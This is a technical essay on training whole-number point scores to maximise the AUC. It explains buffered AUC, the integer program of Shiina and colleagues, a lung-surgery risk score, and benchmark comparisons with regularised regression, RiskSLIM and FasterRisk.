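Minimising the hinge loss can give groups with different risks the same score. For example, with three equally large groups of people whose risks are 30%, 50% and 60%, the loss is lowest when the 30% group scores one unit below the other two, which tie. Raising the 60% group by another unit would reduce the average loss between the top two groups from 0.50 to 0.40. But it would increase the loss between the top and bottom groups from 0.24 to 0.36, because people with a 30% risk sometimes have the outcome when people with a 60% risk don't. The tie lowers the AUC from 0.634 to 0.612, and more data would not help.

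Training on pairs is not automatically better for the AUC than ordinary logistic regression. This matters for point scores because Shiina and colleagues maximise a substitute for the AUC, the buffered AUC, which is based on the hinge loss.

### Point scores are too simple to match the true probabilities

The consistency results compare a model with the best of all possible functions, and a point score may fall far short of that function. A score with six yes-or-no inputs, each worth plus or minus one point, sorts 64 combinations of answers into only seven totals. Even with unlimited data, its logistic loss may stay well above the minimum. In that case the guarantees barely constrain its AUC, and the choice of loss can change which score training selects.

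Suppose a score can use only one of two clinical signs, A or B, and the data contain 100 positive and 100 negative cases. The chosen sign is worth one point, and the analyst can assign each total the risk that best fits the data.

| Sign | Positive cases with it | Negative cases with it | Logistic loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 0.565 | 0.690 |
| B | 75 | 30 | 0.588 | 0.725 |

Logistic loss is lower for A, which identifies a small group with a 95% risk, but the AUC is higher for B, which puts more pairs in the right order. A finer scale like FasterRisk's would not change this, because the predicted risks already match the observed rates exactly.

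Such conflicts are possible, but it is less clear how often they matter in practice. *Does It Pay to Optimize AUC?* (Zhou and Skiena, 2023) tests this most directly. It introduces AUC-opt, a program that finds the linear model with the highest possible AUC on its training data. With two inputs, the ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights and their signs. As the ratio changes, each pair of a positive and a negative case swaps order at one value. AUC-opt sorts these values and goes through them, updating the AUC after each swap.

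On an artificial example designed to be difficult, AUC-opt reached an AUC of 0.70, against 0.57 for logistic regression. Zhou and Skiena then compressed 50 real datasets, most with about 10% positive cases, into two inputs each, and compared AUC-opt with a logistic regression that gave both classes equal total weight. AUC-opt was significantly better on 17 training sets but only 11 test sets, and it was worse on two test sets. With three inputs, it was better on only four training sets. Zhou and Skiena attribute much of the drop on new data to overfitting, since they regularised the logistic regression but not AUC-opt.

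Kotłowski and colleagues found even less benefit from training on pairs. They trained linear models on artificial data with 50 inputs, using either logistic loss or pairwise hinge loss. Even when the outcomes followed rules that no linear model could match, the average AUCs differed by at most about 0.01. On 11 real datasets, the pairwise method had the higher AUC on seven, usually by a small margin. The exception was Haberman, a small dataset on survival after breast cancer surgery, where its AUC was 0.685 against 0.618. So a model that cannot match the true risks does not necessarily rank much better when trained on pairs.

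The evidence for AUC training is better among more flexible models. In another test on 50 datasets, Zhou and Skiena found that RankBoost had a significantly higher AUC than AdaBoost on 35 and a lower one on three. Gao and Zhou had shown that the two methods are equivalent with unlimited data, so RankBoost's advantage probably comes from how they behave with limited data. But a balanced random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, beat RankBoost on 35 datasets and lost on eight.

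None of these experiments used whole-number points. Ustun and Rudin's breast-lesion scores show that logistic loss and the AUC can disagree for real point scores, but the AUCs differed by only 0.003. AUC training may plausibly help more as the points become coarser, but this is still a conjecture. A fair test would choose points from the same inputs and within the same limits, once to minimise logistic loss and once to maximise the AUC. Shiina and colleagues instead compared their method with regularised and stepwise regressions.

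### Methods of AUC training

Researchers have trained models to maximise the AUC since the late 1990s. This is difficult mainly because the AUC changes only when a pair swaps order. A tiny change in the weights usually swaps no pairs, so the AUC stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

Exact methods quickly become too slow as the number of inputs grows. Zhou and Skiena proved that finding the best linear model is NP-complete when the number of inputs is not fixed, so no known method is fast in every case. The running time of AUC-opt, an exact method, grows roughly in proportion to the number of positive-negative pairs when there are two inputs, but to the fifth power of that number when there are six. With 100 positive and 900 negative cases, there are 90,000 pairs, and the fifth power of that is about 6 × 10²⁴.

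Most methods therefore replace the count of wrongly ordered pairs with a pairwise loss, which can still be slow to minimise when there are many pairs. *Directly and Efficiently Optimizing Prediction Error and AUC of Linear Classifiers* (2018) reports that minimising a pairwise hinge loss took almost eight hours on a dataset of handwritten digits. A more direct approximation of the AUC took less than a second and gave almost the same result, 0.994 against 0.993.

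Shiina and colleagues divide the existing algorithms into four families and argue that most are unsuitable for whole-number points because they lack theoretical guarantees or need repeated calculations.

- **Gradient methods** improve the weights in many small steps. Yang and Ying describe versions that use a squared pairwise loss and keep track of average scores, so that they never have to list the pairs. Whole-number points can't change in small steps, and rounding the final weights would bring back the ties and reversals that rounding causes in logistic regression.
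- **Cutting-plane methods**, such as SVM-Perf, solve a series of simpler problems, each with more constraints than the last. With whole-number points, every one of these problems can require a long search, which is what made the simple version of RiskSLIM stall.
- **Boosting methods**, such as RankBoost, add one rule at a time and give it a decimal weight. An early choice can't take account of later ones, whereas the best short score may depend on choosing all the inputs and points together.
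- **Linear and quadratic programming** find the best weights subject to a list of constraints. The hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so linear constraints can describe it exactly, and a solver can add whole-number limits to the same problem.

The last approach fits point scores best, even though the hinge loss is inconsistent. Zhou and Skiena cite a 2018 method by Rudin and Wang that had already used integer programming to optimise ranking measures directly. But Shiina and colleagues know of no study before theirs that directly maximised the AUC of a point score.

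## How can the AUC be maximised when points must be small whole numbers?

An integer-programming solver can search through whole-number scores, as it does for SLIM and RiskSLIM, but it works best with linear functions, and the AUC changes in steps. Shiina and colleagues therefore aim to maximise the buffered AUC (bAUC), a lower bound on the AUC built from the hinge loss. This bound is easy to interpret when total scores are whole numbers, although their program does not maximise it exactly.

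### Why steps cause trouble

Weights that lie between two good sets of weights can rank people worse than either set, which adds to the difficulty caused by the flat stretches between swaps. Suppose one negative case has results of 0 on two laboratory tests, and three positive cases have results of (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (3, 3).

| Weights | Totals of the positive cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First test only | 1, −2, 3 | 0.667 |
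| Second test only | −2, 1, 3 | 0.667 |
| Both tests equally | −1, −1, 6 | 0.333 |

Zhou and Skiena use data of this kind to prove that the problem is NP-complete. They put one negative case at the centre of a sphere and the positive cases on its surface. Maximising the AUC then means finding the half of the sphere that contains the most positive cases, which earlier work had shown to be NP-complete.

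A solver can still maximise the AUC exactly if each pair of a positive and a negative case has its own binary variable recording whether the pair is ranked correctly. Rudin and Wang (2018), in *Direct Learning to Rank and Rerank*, wrote integer programs for a family of ranking measures that includes the AUC. They show that such a program must treat a tie as a mistake. If ties counted as correct, the solver could give everyone the same total and the ranking would count as perfect.

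Let *s*ᵢ be the total of a positive case and *s*ₖ that of a negative one. A variable *u* that may equal 1 only when the positive case has the higher total needs a constraint such as

*s*ᵢ − *s*ₖ ≥ 1 − B(1 − *u*)

where B is large enough to make the constraint harmless when *u* is 0. If totals can differ by up to 9 points, B must be 10. The solver begins by allowing fractional values, and a pair that is wrong by one point can then have *u* = 0.8, almost as much as a correct pair. The solver's estimate of the best possible AUC therefore starts far too high, and it may have to branch on thousands of these variables to bring it down.

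Rudin and Wang consider exact ranking of a long list too computationally demanding. They first rank everyone with a simple method such as logistic regression, then apply the exact method only to people near the top of that ranking. Shiina and colleagues leave exact maximisation of a point score's AUC to future research.

### Buffered AUC

For each pair of one positive and one negative case, let *d* be the negative case's total minus the positive case's. The pair is ordered correctly if *d* is below zero, tied if it is zero and inverted if it is above zero. If ties count as errors, the AUC is 1 minus the share of pairs with *d* ≥ 0.

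This share is the average of a step that jumps from 0 to 1 when *d* reaches zero. The bAUC replaces the step with a hinge of width γ:

max(0, *d* + γ) / γ

The hinge is 0 until *d* reaches −γ, rises in a straight line to 1 at *d* = 0, and keeps rising at the same rate. It never lies below the step, so its average is at least the share of misordered pairs. One minus the average is therefore a lower bound on the AUC, whatever the value of γ. The bAUC is the highest of these bounds:

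bAUC = 1 − (smallest average of max(0, *d* + γ) / γ over all γ > 0)

Norton and Uryasev (2019) introduced buffered AUC in *Maximization of AUC and Buffered AUC in binary classification* and describe it as the tightest concave lower bound on the AUC. For example, two positive cases might have totals of 5 and 1, and two negative cases totals of 0 and 3.

| Positive and negative totals | *d* | Hinge, γ = 1 | Hinge, γ = 2 | Hinge, γ = 3 |
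|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| **One minus the average** | | **0.25** | **0.375** | **0.333** |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. The best value of γ is 2, which gives a bAUC of 0.375. Stony Brook University's *bAUC_bROC_calculation* code finds this optimum with a small linear program whose only unknowns are 1/γ and one hinge value per pair.

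The bAUC can also be found without hinges. *Buffered probability of exceedance* defines the general quantity behind the bAUC as the probability of a tail whose average equals a threshold, here zero. The tail starts with the worst pair and takes in the next worst until the average of *d* falls to zero. In the example, it contains the pair at 2, the pair at −1 and half of the pair at −2, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. That is 2.5 of the four pairs, or 0.625, so the bAUC is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. A badly inverted pair lowers the bAUC more than a narrowly inverted one because it takes more correct pairs to cancel it out.

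This makes the bAUC easier to maximise. In the laboratory example, the AUC falls from 0.667 to 0.333 when the two tests have equal weight, but the bAUC is 0.222 for all three sets of weights. In general, a mixture of two sets of weights never has a lower bAUC than the worse of the two.

Norton and Uryasev also prove that popular support vector machines for ranking, which minimise a pairwise hinge loss, maximise a generalised form of the bAUC. The objective was therefore familiar before it had this name. Shiina and colleagues add the search over whole-number points with a limit on the number of questions.

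The hinge loss is inconsistent with the AUC, as Gao and Zhou proved, but Rudin and Wang argue that consistency is generally of little relevance in practice. They give an example with a single input and four clusters of people:

| Input near | People |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 negative |
| 1 | 3,000 positive |
| 0 | 3,000 negative |
| −10 | 80 positive |

Giving the input a weight of 1 produces an AUC of 0.97, and a weight of −1 reverses the order and produces 0.03. Although the exponential loss is consistent, it favours the reversed order here, averaging 2.6 for that order and about 600 for the good one, because it penalises the 80 distant positive cases so heavily. The hinge loss favours the good order, averaging 0.30 for it and 1.94 for the reversed one. The example depends on the scale. A weight of 0.1 also gives the good order and has an exponential loss of only 0.95, but it isn't available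 when points must be whole numbers.

### The program line by line

The program of Shiina and colleagues fixes γ at 1 and gives each pair of a positive case *i* and a negative case *k* a variable *v*ᵢₖ. The solver looks for the points that

minimise (average of *v*ᵢₖ over all pairs) + 0.005 × (sum of absolute points)

subject to four sets of constraints:

1. *v*ᵢₖ ≥ *s*ₖ − *s*ᵢ + 1 and *v*ᵢₖ ≥ 0, for every pair.
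2. −M*z* ≤ *w* ≤ M*z*, where *w* is the points for an answer and *z* is the on-off variable for its question.
3. The sum of the *z* variables is at most θ, the limit on questions.
4. Every *w* is a whole number and every *z* is 0 or 1.

The first set of constraints reproduces the hinge. Since the solver minimises the average, it makes each *v*ᵢₖ as small as the constraints allow, which is max(0, *d* + 1). These variables can take any value from zero upwards, so the solver never has to branch on them. For the lung-surgery data that Shiina and colleagues use, only the points for 34 answers and the on-off variables for 16 questions must be whole numbers.

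The second set keeps each question's points between −M and M, and forces them to zero if the score does not include that question. Shiina and colleagues used an M of 1 or 2 in their tests, so that a user only adds or subtracts 1 or 2.

θ limits the number of questions, not the number of yes-or-no answers derived from them. Each numerical input becomes three such answers, with cut-offs that divide people into roughly equal thirds, and each categorical input with many values becomes at most four. A nurse who asks a patient's age learns which age band applies, so using two bands takes no more effort than using one. RiskSLIM would penalise each band separately.

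The last part of the objective is an L1 penalty. Each point must reduce the average pair loss by more than 0.005 to be worth including. With 45 positive and 255 negative cases, which form 11,475 pairs, that is a total reduction of about 57. The penalty also makes the solver choose the version with the fewest points when several versions are otherwise equivalent. For example, adding one point to all three age bands would raise everybody's total by 1 without changing the difference within any pair. The program stores positive and negative points in separate variables so that it can write absolute values as linear terms.

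A constant added to every total also cancels out within each pair, so the program has no intercept. Shiina and colleagues estimate one afterwards by logistic regression with the points fixed, which gives a formula for converting totals into probabilities. The intercept makes the average predicted risk match the observed rate in the data used to fit it, but it cannot correct the spread of the risks. Each point multiplies the odds by e, as in RiskSLIM, although the ranking objective does not ensure that this factor is right. An analyst could also fit a multiplier, as FasterRisk does, without changing the AUC.

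### What the objective counts

When all points are whole numbers, *d* is a whole number too, so a correctly ordered pair has a *d* of −1 or less and a loss of 0. A tie has a loss of 1, and a pair inverted by *k* points has a loss of 1 + *k*. Apart from the small L1 penalty, minimising the average loss is the same as maximising 1 minus that average, which is called the program's value here.

| Pair | Cost | Contribution to the value | Credit in the usual AUC |
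|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by any margin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tied | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Inverted by 1 point | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Inverted by 2 points | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Inverted by *k* points | 1 + *k* | −*k* | 0 |

In the first three rows, the contribution to the value is twice the AUC credit minus 1. If no pair is inverted by more than one point, then

value = 2 × AUC − 1

and maximising the value maximises the usual AUC exactly, with half credit for ties. The formula that Shiina and colleagues start from counts ties as errors, but with whole-number totals the hinge puts a tie midway between a correct pair and a pair inverted by one point.

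The earlier stroke example shows this. It has eight correct pairs, three ties and one pair inverted by a single point. The ties add 3 to the total penalty and the inverted pair adds 2, so the value is 1 − 5/12 = 0.583. This matches 2 × 0.792 − 1, up to rounding.

With larger inversions, the value no longer tracks the AUC, because each extra point lowers the value while the AUC stays the same. This is also why minimising the hinge loss can leave groups with different risks tied. Large inversions should be rarer when M is 1 and the score has few questions, since the totals then cover a narrow range. The program should therefore track the AUC most closely for the simplest scores.

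### What fixing γ at 1 leaves out

Shiina and colleagues present their program as maximising the bAUC, but the program fixes γ, while the bAUC uses the best γ. With decimal weights this makes no difference, because the solver can rescale the weights instead. Dividing every weight by γ also divides every *d* by γ, so a hinge of width 1 on the new totals gives the same result as a hinge of width γ on the old ones.

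Whole-number points can't always shrink in this way. The example with positive totals of 5 and 1 and negative totals of 0 and 3 needs γ = 2. Halving the totals would give 2.5, 0.5, 0 and 1.5, and raise the program's value to 0.375, equal to the bAUC. Whole-number points cannot produce those totals, so the value stays at 0.25. Shiina and colleagues do not discuss this gap, but it follows from their formulas.

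A γ below 1 never helps when totals are whole numbers. Correct pairs already cost nothing at γ = 1, and narrowing the hinge further only makes inversions more expensive. So the gap always runs in the same direction:

program's value ≤ bAUC ≤ AUC with ties as errors ≤ AUC with half credit for ties

The program therefore maximises a lower bound on a lower bound, which can change the score it selects. Suppose each person in the example represents ten people with the same total, and a rival score has a single question that half of the positive cases and a fifth of the negative cases answer with yes.

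| Score | Program's value | bAUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals of 5 and 1 against 0 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| One yes-or-no question | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

If these were the only two scores available, the program would select the single question, although the other score has a higher bAUC and a higher AUC.

An analyst could fix this by solving the program for γ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeping the score with the highest bAUC. For each fixed γ, the program remains linear if the constraint becomes *v*ᵢₖ ≥ *s*ₖ − *s*ᵢ + γ and the average hinge loss is divided by γ. Only whole values need checking, because the average hinge loss is lowest when γ equals the whole-number margin of some correctly ordered pair. This would maximise the bAUC properly, apart from the L1 penalty, but would take several times as long. It might not raise the AUC, since a wider hinge also penalises pairs that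 are correctly ordered by only one point. How often the gap matters on real data is unknown. It does not affect the test results that Shiina and colleagues report, which are ordinary AUCs on new cases.

### Too many pairs

Logistic loss has one term per person, but the AUC can't be split up this way, as Yang and Ying point out. The program therefore needs a variable and a constraint for every pair. Shiina and colleagues train on 80% of each of four public data sets, whose sizes imply the following approximate counts.

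| Prediction | Training cases | Pairs | Pairs in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of lung surgery | 376 | 18,000 | 11,000 |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 6,499 | 10 million | 22,000 |
| Whether a bank's client opens a deposit | 36,169 | 131 million | 9,000 |
| Income above $50,000 ("adult") | 39,074 | 269 million | 16,000 |

Storing one ordinary decimal number for each pair in the adult data would take about 2 gigabytes, before counting the constraints. Shiina and colleagues used a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. They drew 300 cases at random from each training set and solved the program using only those cases, which took about 10 seconds to two minutes on average.

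The search time depended on the limits as well as the data. With six questions, raising M from 1 to 2 increased the average time on the adult data from 43 to 113 seconds. On the surgery data, however, allowing eight questions instead of four cut the time from 17 to 11 seconds.

Sampling weakens the main advantage of an exact solver. Any proof that no other score is better applies only to the 300 sampled cases, which are less than 1% of the adult training set. A sample of the bank data contains only about 34 positive cases. With so few, the measured AUC of a score whose true AUC is 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the score that ranks the sample best could easily differ from the one that ranks the whole population best. Shiina and colleagues suggest that sampling explains their method's weak results on the bank data.

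Calculating the AUC of a finished score takes much less computation than searching for a score. It requires only the number of positive and negative cases with each total, and a short score has perhaps ten totals. One could therefore solve the program for several samples and compare the resulting scores on the full training set, which Shiina and colleagues did not try.

### Exact AUC training for decision trees

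Decision trees, another kind of transparent model, can be trained on the AUC itself rather than a substitute. A tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort people into groups, called leaves. Everyone in a leaf has the same predicted risk, so the AUC depends only on how many positive and negative cases each leaf contains. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, use this to calculate the AUC quickly while searching for the best tree. Their method, GOSDT, ranks the leaves by their share of positive cases and gives half credit for each positive-negative pair in the same leaf. It also adds a penalty for each leaf.

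GOSDT avoids examining every tree by calculating the highest AUC that an unfinished tree could reach. Suppose there are ten positive and ten negative cases, and one finished leaf contains six positives and two negatives. The other four positives and eight negatives are in leaves that the method may still split. At best, further splits would separate them perfectly, with the four positives ranked above the finished leaf and the eight negatives below it. Of the 100 pairs, 88 would then be correct and 12 tied, for an AUC of 0.94. If the search has already found a tree that scores better than this after the penalty for leaves, it can discard the unfinished tree and every tree that could be grown from it.

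The bound works because later questions cannot change a finished leaf. A point score has no such finished part, since changing the points for diabetes moves every patient with diabetes up or down relative to everyone else. Lin and colleagues found that different objectives produced different trees, but they show this with ROC curves on training data, which doesn't establish that training for the AUC ranks new people better. They also describe GOSDT as most effective with a small or medium number of inputs.

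### A score for lung surgery

Shiina and colleagues publish one of their scores for predicting death within a year of an operation for lung cancer. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Thoracic Surgery Data* (2013) describes the 470 patients in their data, who had major lung operations in Wrocław, Poland, between 2007 and 2011. Seventy of them died within a year. The solver could use up to six questions and up to 2 points per answer. The last column comes from the repository's counts.

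| Question | Answer | Points | Patients with this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Yes | +1 | 35 |
| Smoking | Yes | +1 | 386 |
| Diagnosis | Group DGN5 | +2 | 15 |
| | Group DGN6 | −1 | 4 |
| Air breathed out in one second | 3 litres or more | −1 | Not listed |
| Performance status | PRZ2, the worst of three grades | +1 | 27 |
| Tumour size | OC14, the largest of four sizes | +2 | 17 |

All other answers are worth nothing. The totals run from −2 to 7.

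| Total | Risk of death | Total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8% | 3 | 54.7% |
| −1 | 2.2% | 4 | 76.6% |
| 0 | 5.7% | 5 | 89.9% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 6 | 96.0% |
| 2 | 30.7% | 7 | 98.5% |

A smoker with diabetes and weak lungs, but none of the other listed answers, has 2 points and a risk of 30.7%. The same patient with a tumour of the largest size would have 4 points and a risk of 76.6%.

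Shiina and colleagues note that the points agree with medical knowledge, since diabetes, smoking and a large tumour raise the risk and good lung function lowers it. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only some of the table. The repository doesn't say which standard disease codes make up each diagnosis group, so a doctor with only its description could not judge whether DGN5 deserves 2 points. The largest tumour size earns 2 points, but the second-largest earns none. An analyst who found this jump implausible could add a constraint on how the points rise with size.

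Several of the points rest on very few patients. Only four people belong to DGN6, and a random sample of 300 would contain two or three of them. Such a small group can still be worth a point. If three of them are among 255 survivors, they appear in 1.2% of the pairs. The gain from lowering their totals by 1 would then outweigh the penalty of 0.005 if at least 43% of the patients who died would otherwise have totals no higher than theirs. A few chance survivals could be enough to meet that condition.

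The lung measurements also contain errors. The repository lists a maximum of 86.3 for the air breathed out in the first second but only 6.3 for the total that a patient could breathe out, which should be larger. These errors have a limited effect on the score, because an impossible reading counts as "3 litres or more" and cannot change a total by more than one point.

The highest risks in the table are extrapolations. A patient needs the largest tumour, diagnosis DGN5, the worst performance status, diabetes and a history of smoking to reach 7 points. If these factors were unrelated, only about four patients in a million would have all five, so the 98.5% figure almost certainly comes from the logistic formula and not from any patient in the data.

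## Does direct AUC training beat L1, elastic-net and stepwise selection?

Direct AUC training usually beats the other methods when an answer can be worth at most one point, but rarely when it can be worth two. In 2026, Shiina and colleagues compared their method with L1 regularisation, the elastic net, forward selection and backward elimination, and theirs had the highest average AUC on three of four datasets. However, much of this lead arose because rounding lowered the other methods' AUC, and there are less damaging ways to round.

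### How the rivals choose their inputs

All four rivals fit a logistic regression with decimal weights. They differ in how they cut it down to a few questions.

L1 regularisation, or the lasso, looks for the weights that

minimise (average logistic loss) + λ × (sum of absolute weights)

When λ is very large, every weight is zero. As the analyst lowers λ, inputs enter the model and their weights grow. Shiina and colleagues kept the most strongly penalised model that used about the permitted number of questions.

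The penalty also distorts the remaining weights. In the simplest case, a linear regression with unrelated inputs on the same scale, it shrinks every weight toward zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.3, weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.7, 0.2 and 0. This removes the third input, as intended, but the second weight falls from half of the first to less than a third of it.

In this experiment, the elastic net mixes this penalty equally with one on the squared weights. The squared penalty is smaller when weight is spread over inputs that carry the same information. Suppose two answers always occur together and need a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split, but the sum of squares is 1 if one answer takes all the weight and 0.5 if each takes half. The elastic net therefore tends to keep both answers, which wastes one of the four questions the score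 allows.

Forward selection starts with no answers as inputs, adds the one that raises the AUC most, and repeats this until it reaches the limit on questions. Backward elimination starts with every answer and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the AUC least. Shiina and colleagues measured these changes on a fifth of the training data, held back for this purpose. Both stepwise methods therefore use the AUC to choose inputs and logistic loss only to set the weights, so the experiment does not compare AUC training with methods that ignore the AUC.

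Another competitor solves the direct method's program with decimal weights and then rounds them, which separates the effect of the objective from that of the whole-number search.

### Rounding to one or two points

Shiina and colleagues converted every decimal weight to points with one formula, where M is the most points an answer can have:

points = (M + 0.49) × weight / (largest absolute weight), rounded to the nearest whole number

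The six regression weights used earlier to illustrate rounding show what this does.

| Input | Weight | Points if M = 1 | Points if M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.45 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

With M = 1, an answer gets no points if its weight is less than about a third of the largest. With M = 2, the cut-off is about a fifth. One answer with an unusually large weight can therefore leave most of the others with no points.

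L1 shrinkage makes such losses more likely. At M = 1, weights of 1.0 and 0.5 would each round to one point, but if L1 shrank them to 0.7 and 0.2, the second would round to zero. Refitting the regression on the chosen inputs without a penalty would restore the original ratio before rounding.

Some results suggest that rounding removed most of the questions from the rival methods' scores. On the mushroom data at M = 1, the elastic net had an AUC of 0.889 whether the limit was four or six questions. Ustun and Rudin obtained 0.890 on the same data from a score that rounding had reduced to a single input, so the elastic net's "four-question" score probably contained only one question too.

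### Results on four datasets

Shiina and colleagues randomly split each dataset five times, using 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing. They set M to 1 or 2 and limited the score to four, six or eight questions, which gives six settings per dataset. The table shows the test AUC averaged over all six settings.

| Method | Surgery | Mushroom | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, whole-number search | 0.619 | 0.987 | 0.634 | 0.856 |
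| Direct, rounded afterwards | 0.616 | 0.982 | 0.618 | 0.840 |
| L1 | 0.594 | 0.974 | 0.675 | 0.835 |
| Elastic net | 0.553 | 0.927 | 0.633 | 0.822 |
| Forward selection | 0.557 | 0.976 | 0.686 | 0.833 |
| Backward elimination | 0.594 | 0.956 | 0.683 | 0.837 |

These averages combine results that differ greatly between the two values of M. For each value, the next table compares the direct method with whichever of the four conventional methods had the highest average.

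| Dataset | M = 1: direct | M = 1: best rival | M = 2: direct | M = 2: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.619 | 0.583 | 0.618 | 0.606 |
| Mushroom | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Bank | 0.635 | 0.672 | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| Adult | 0.854 | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.856 |

When answers can be worth two points (M = 2) instead of at most one (M = 1), the direct method's lead on the adult data falls from 0.034 to 0.003, and forward selection overtakes the direct method on the mushroom data. Across the four datasets, the direct method has the highest AUC of all six methods in eight of the twelve settings with M = 1, but in only one of the twelve with M = 2.

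Adding questions also narrowed the direct method's lead over the conventional methods. On the adult data with M = 1, its lead over the best conventional method was 0.037 with four questions, 0.020 with six and 0.006 with eight.

Comparing the two versions of direct training shows where the gain comes from. Both have the same objective and train on 300 cases, but only one searches among whole numbers.

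| Dataset | M = 1: whole-number search | M = 1: rounded | M = 2: whole-number search | M = 2: rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.618 | 0.619 |
| Mushroom | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Bank | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.633 | 0.641 |
| Adult | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.859 | 0.856 |

Searching among whole numbers raised the AUC by about 0.02 on average at M = 1 but did not raise it at M = 2. The evidence for the AUC objective is less clear. At M = 2, the rounded version of direct training beat the best conventional method only on the surgery data, tied with it on the adult data and did worse on the other two datasets. Training on so few cases may have hurt its performance.

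### How much the comparison can bear

The surgery result is very uncertain. Each test set has 94 patients, about 14 of whom died within a year. Moving one of these 14 from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by 0.07. The direct method's average lead over L1 is 0.025, while its standard error in a single setting is usually about 0.03. The five splits also reuse the same 470 patients, so these standard errors may be too small.

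The stepwise methods had a further handicap on the surgery data. They chose inputs by AUC on a held-back fifth of the training set, which contained only about 75 patients and 11 deaths. On the bank data, the same fifth contained about 7,200 clients, about 800 of whom opened a deposit. This may explain why forward selection did poorly on the surgery data but had the best average on the bank data.

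The elastic net's average on the bank data is also misleading, because it includes the AUCs of exactly 0.500 mentioned earlier. Those came with a limit of four questions and suggest an empty model, which a sensible analyst would have noticed and fixed by loosening the penalty. With six or eight questions, the elastic net averaged 0.700, the highest of any method.

The direct method trained on samples of 300, while the other methods could use all the training data. This makes its lead on the adult data at M = 1 more impressive and its loss on the bank data weaker evidence against it. But sampling also makes its results vary more. On the bank data, its standard errors were around 0.02, compared with about 0.003 for the regressions, so an analyst who trained it once could easily get a much worse result than the average.

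The scores also differed slightly in length. Shiina and colleagues tuned the two penalised regressions to use approximately the permitted number of questions, and rounding could then remove some. The direct method had a strict limit, but it could use the full number of questions and have all of them contribute to the score.

Training time matters little, because an organisation trains a score once and may use it for years. On the adult data, with M = 1 and six questions, the average times were:

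| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Direct, whole-number search | 43 |
| Direct, rounded afterwards | 36 |
| L1 | 0.8 |
| Elastic net | 1.8 |
| Forward selection | 5.3 |
| Backward elimination | 71 |

Both direct methods had only 300 cases to process.

More importantly, Shiina and colleagues did not test RiskSLIM or FasterRisk, none of their datasets concerns criminal justice, and only the surgery data is medical.

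### What the RiskSLIM and FasterRisk benchmarks add

Ustun and Rudin had already compared RiskSLIM with rounded regressions on six datasets. They fitted 1,100 penalised logistic regressions to each dataset, with penalties ranging from pure L1 to pure L2. Each final score could use at most five inputs, worth up to 5 points each.

They then tried two strategies. In the traditional one, they chose the best suitable regression and rounded it once, by plain rounding, by rescaling and rounding, or by giving every input one point for or against. In the pooled one, they rounded all 1,100 regressions and chose among the results. In some pooled versions, they also "polished" the scores by changing one input's points at a time whenever this reduced the logistic loss. The table gives the highest test AUC from each strategy.

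| Prediction | Rounded once | Pooled | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Malignant breast lesion | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Rearrest after prison | 0.698 | 0.677 | 0.699 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.875 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| Bank client opens an account | 0.715 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

RiskSLIM beat the best score rounded once by at least 0.02 on four datasets, but pooling closed all or most of the gap on each. An analyst who rounds a regression carefully can therefore get much of the benefit of an exact search. Shiina and colleagues rounded each competing method only once, so a pooled version would have been a tougher test of direct AUC training.

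Giving each chosen input one point, which is essentially Burgess's parole rule, would also have been a natural alternative at M = 1, because it keeps every input the regression selected. On the rearrest data, this rule had an AUC of 0.698, almost the same as RiskSLIM's 0.699. But its predicted risks were wrong by 21.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM. Refitting the risk table would probably have removed part of that error.

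The two benchmarks share some public data, so we can roughly compare RiskSLIM with direct AUC training. On the mushroom data, RiskSLIM's AUC was 0.989, and its final score uses only smell and gill size. The direct method reached 0.985 with four questions and M = 2. On the income data, RiskSLIM's AUC was 0.854, and its score uses marriage, capital gains, age and education. The direct method reached 0.849 with the same settings as before.

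This comparison is not fair, because RiskSLIM could assign up to 5 points to an answer and trained on far more cases, and the two teams prepared the inputs differently. Still, it gives no sign that minimising logistic loss makes a score worse at ranking. The bank results are not even roughly comparable, because Ustun and Rudin used a version of the data that includes interest rates and employment figures.

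Liu and colleagues tested FasterRisk against RiskSLIM and pooled elastic nets on nine datasets, with two to ten inputs per score. They report that FasterRisk had higher AUCs than the other methods, by a large margin on the COMPAS data and on a dataset of loan defaults. Both of these datasets contain many closely related inputs, such as "aged 23 or under" and "aged 33 or under". The COMPAS data are American records collected to study a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and another of the nine datasets covers reoffending using Dutch criminal records.

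Besides the poor fit that a strong penalty causes, they note that it is hard to get a score of a chosen size from the elastic net. On the breast-lesion data, two of the pooled methods produced no ten-input score after rounding.

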